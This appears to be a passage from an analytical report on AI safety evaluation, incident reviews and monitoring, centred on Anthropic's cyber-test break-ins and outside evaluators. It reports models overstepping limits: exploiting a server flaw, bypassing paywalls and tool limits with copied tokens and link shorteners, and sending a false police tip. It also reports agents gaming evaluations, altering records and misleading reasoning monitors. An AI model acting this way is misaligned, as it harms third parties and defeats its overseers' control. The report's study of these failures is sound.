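Some tests have had real effects without any configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in an exercise, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. It comes from a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards off, and neither condition applies in ordinary use.

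Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of milder cases from more ordinary work. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

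The best-documented case involves a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

1. On 18 July, the model reached a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene.
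2. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators.
3. On 28 September, 72 days later, Anthropic discovered the submission.
4. On 7 October, by most accounts, it told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

The instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms, so the people who wrote the test share the blame. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. In most of the other cases, Anthropic saw what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. For example, one state agency's public dashboard contained an access token, which Mythos 5 copied so that it could search the agency's database without paying.

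Anthropic found most of the cases by searching old transcripts, starting in July 2026. It first searched cybersecurity tests, then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts searched, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Anthropic does give a total for the more serious break-ins. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no case as severe as the four it already knew of. Neither this failure rate of four in 481 million nor the nine in 43 from the institute's exercise predicts what users will see. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no chance to do this kind of harm, while the exercise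 gave it an unusually good one.

Pre-release testing gave Anthropic no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. Similarly, most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only risks their designers foresaw.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. The company says the monitoring blocked every case in the October report. But those cases prompted it to build the monitoring, so the result resembles a model's score on its own training data. Testing the monitoring on new kinds of misbehaviour would be fairer.

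### From small models to production

Safety training methods that win on a benchmark also have to work in the models people use. Anthropic has begun using AI agents to look for such methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, built on the results and outperformed human researchers. According to an anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), the agents scored 97% and the humans 23%, the cost was $18,000, and the agents tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

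In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception. The agents improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap that the study measured for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the 28 humans had at most eight hours to develop their methods. Still, the agents did no better when they were given the humans' ideas to start from.

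Agents that repeatedly test methods against one benchmark can inflate its scores through selection and adaptive overfitting, so the follow-up checks matter more than the 85%. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated multi-turn conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. This is good evidence that the gains hold on new tests and under a moderate shift in conditions.

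Those checks did not use a production model. A method that removes one fault from a small model would have to work in a much larger one, after far more training, without undoing the developer's other safety work. The evidence from production is more indirect. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident had generally declined across its released models. In an experiment, adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in that training. The company thinks this may explain some of the decline, but it could not identify a definite cause of the problem.

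A model can also do well on one test and still have related faults. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail in invented office scenarios, and it later reported substantial progress on those tests. It then published follow-up work describing agents with faults that would not lower their scores on the blackmail tests: they altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was standing in for them.

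*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same concern to research that agents do themselves. It argues that automated work could produce badly misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The paper does not measure how often such errors occur, but agents that game an evaluation, as the blog post describes, would produce this kind of misleading evidence.

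### Tests from real conversations, and monitoring in use

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 incident and has added similar exercises to its pre-release testing. Such tests catch repeats of a known failure, but Anthropic still describes it as an open research problem to build alignment tests that are representative of behaviour in deployment.

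A developer could check a test's value by using it to make a forecast:

1. Draw a random sample of 10,000 recent conversations with the current model, from users who have agreed to this.
2. Remove the last reply in each, and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Grade the replies. If 12 are failures, the forecast is a failure rate of 0.12%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.21%.
4. After release, grade a fresh sample in the same way and compare the two rates.

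Because real people wrote the requests, this test contains fewer clues that it is a test and covers the right mix of subjects. However, it can't show how a conversation would have continued after the new reply. It suits chatbots better than agents, whose tools the developer would have to simulate. Also, 10,000 conversations are too few to measure a failure that happens once in a million.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from both tests and monitoring of the model in use. In coding tests where researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response, the model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Monitoring found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These are different behaviours, so the ratio between their rates means little.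 The tests were also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes them useful for comparing models (Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40% to 48%) but a poor estimate of everyday behaviour. The monitoring figures may also be too low, because monitoring can miss some cases.

How much a monitor detects depends on what it reads. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the three break-ins it had studied in depth. Its live monitors for such behaviour caught it reliably. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three break-ins, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 break-in, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitors too. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had shown that training can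 hide shortcuts from such monitors, but here biased reasoning misled them without any such penalty.

The delay before someone acts also matters. The search that found the police tip happened weeks after the event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer classifier that works in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

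Monitoring can also reveal what users do with a model, which no pre-release test can. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. The cases are a selection, so they show that such misuse happens but not how common it is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

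All the monitoring figures come from the company that sells the model, but Anthropic now gives outsiders more opportunity to check. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The aim is for evaluators to know as much about the company's systems as the company does, including facts it won't publish. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company, and METR publishes its own results. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November.

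The first results appeared on 5 November. METR had estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, a speed-up partly due to AI now doing some of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

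The evaluators treated that benchmark result with caution. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning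 and have to trust METR about it.

METR did not fully agree with Anthropic, which is a reason to trust its evaluation. Anthropic had judged that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

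Preparing for outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to discover a gap in its own review. Its first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missed set contained the fourth incident, from January. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.
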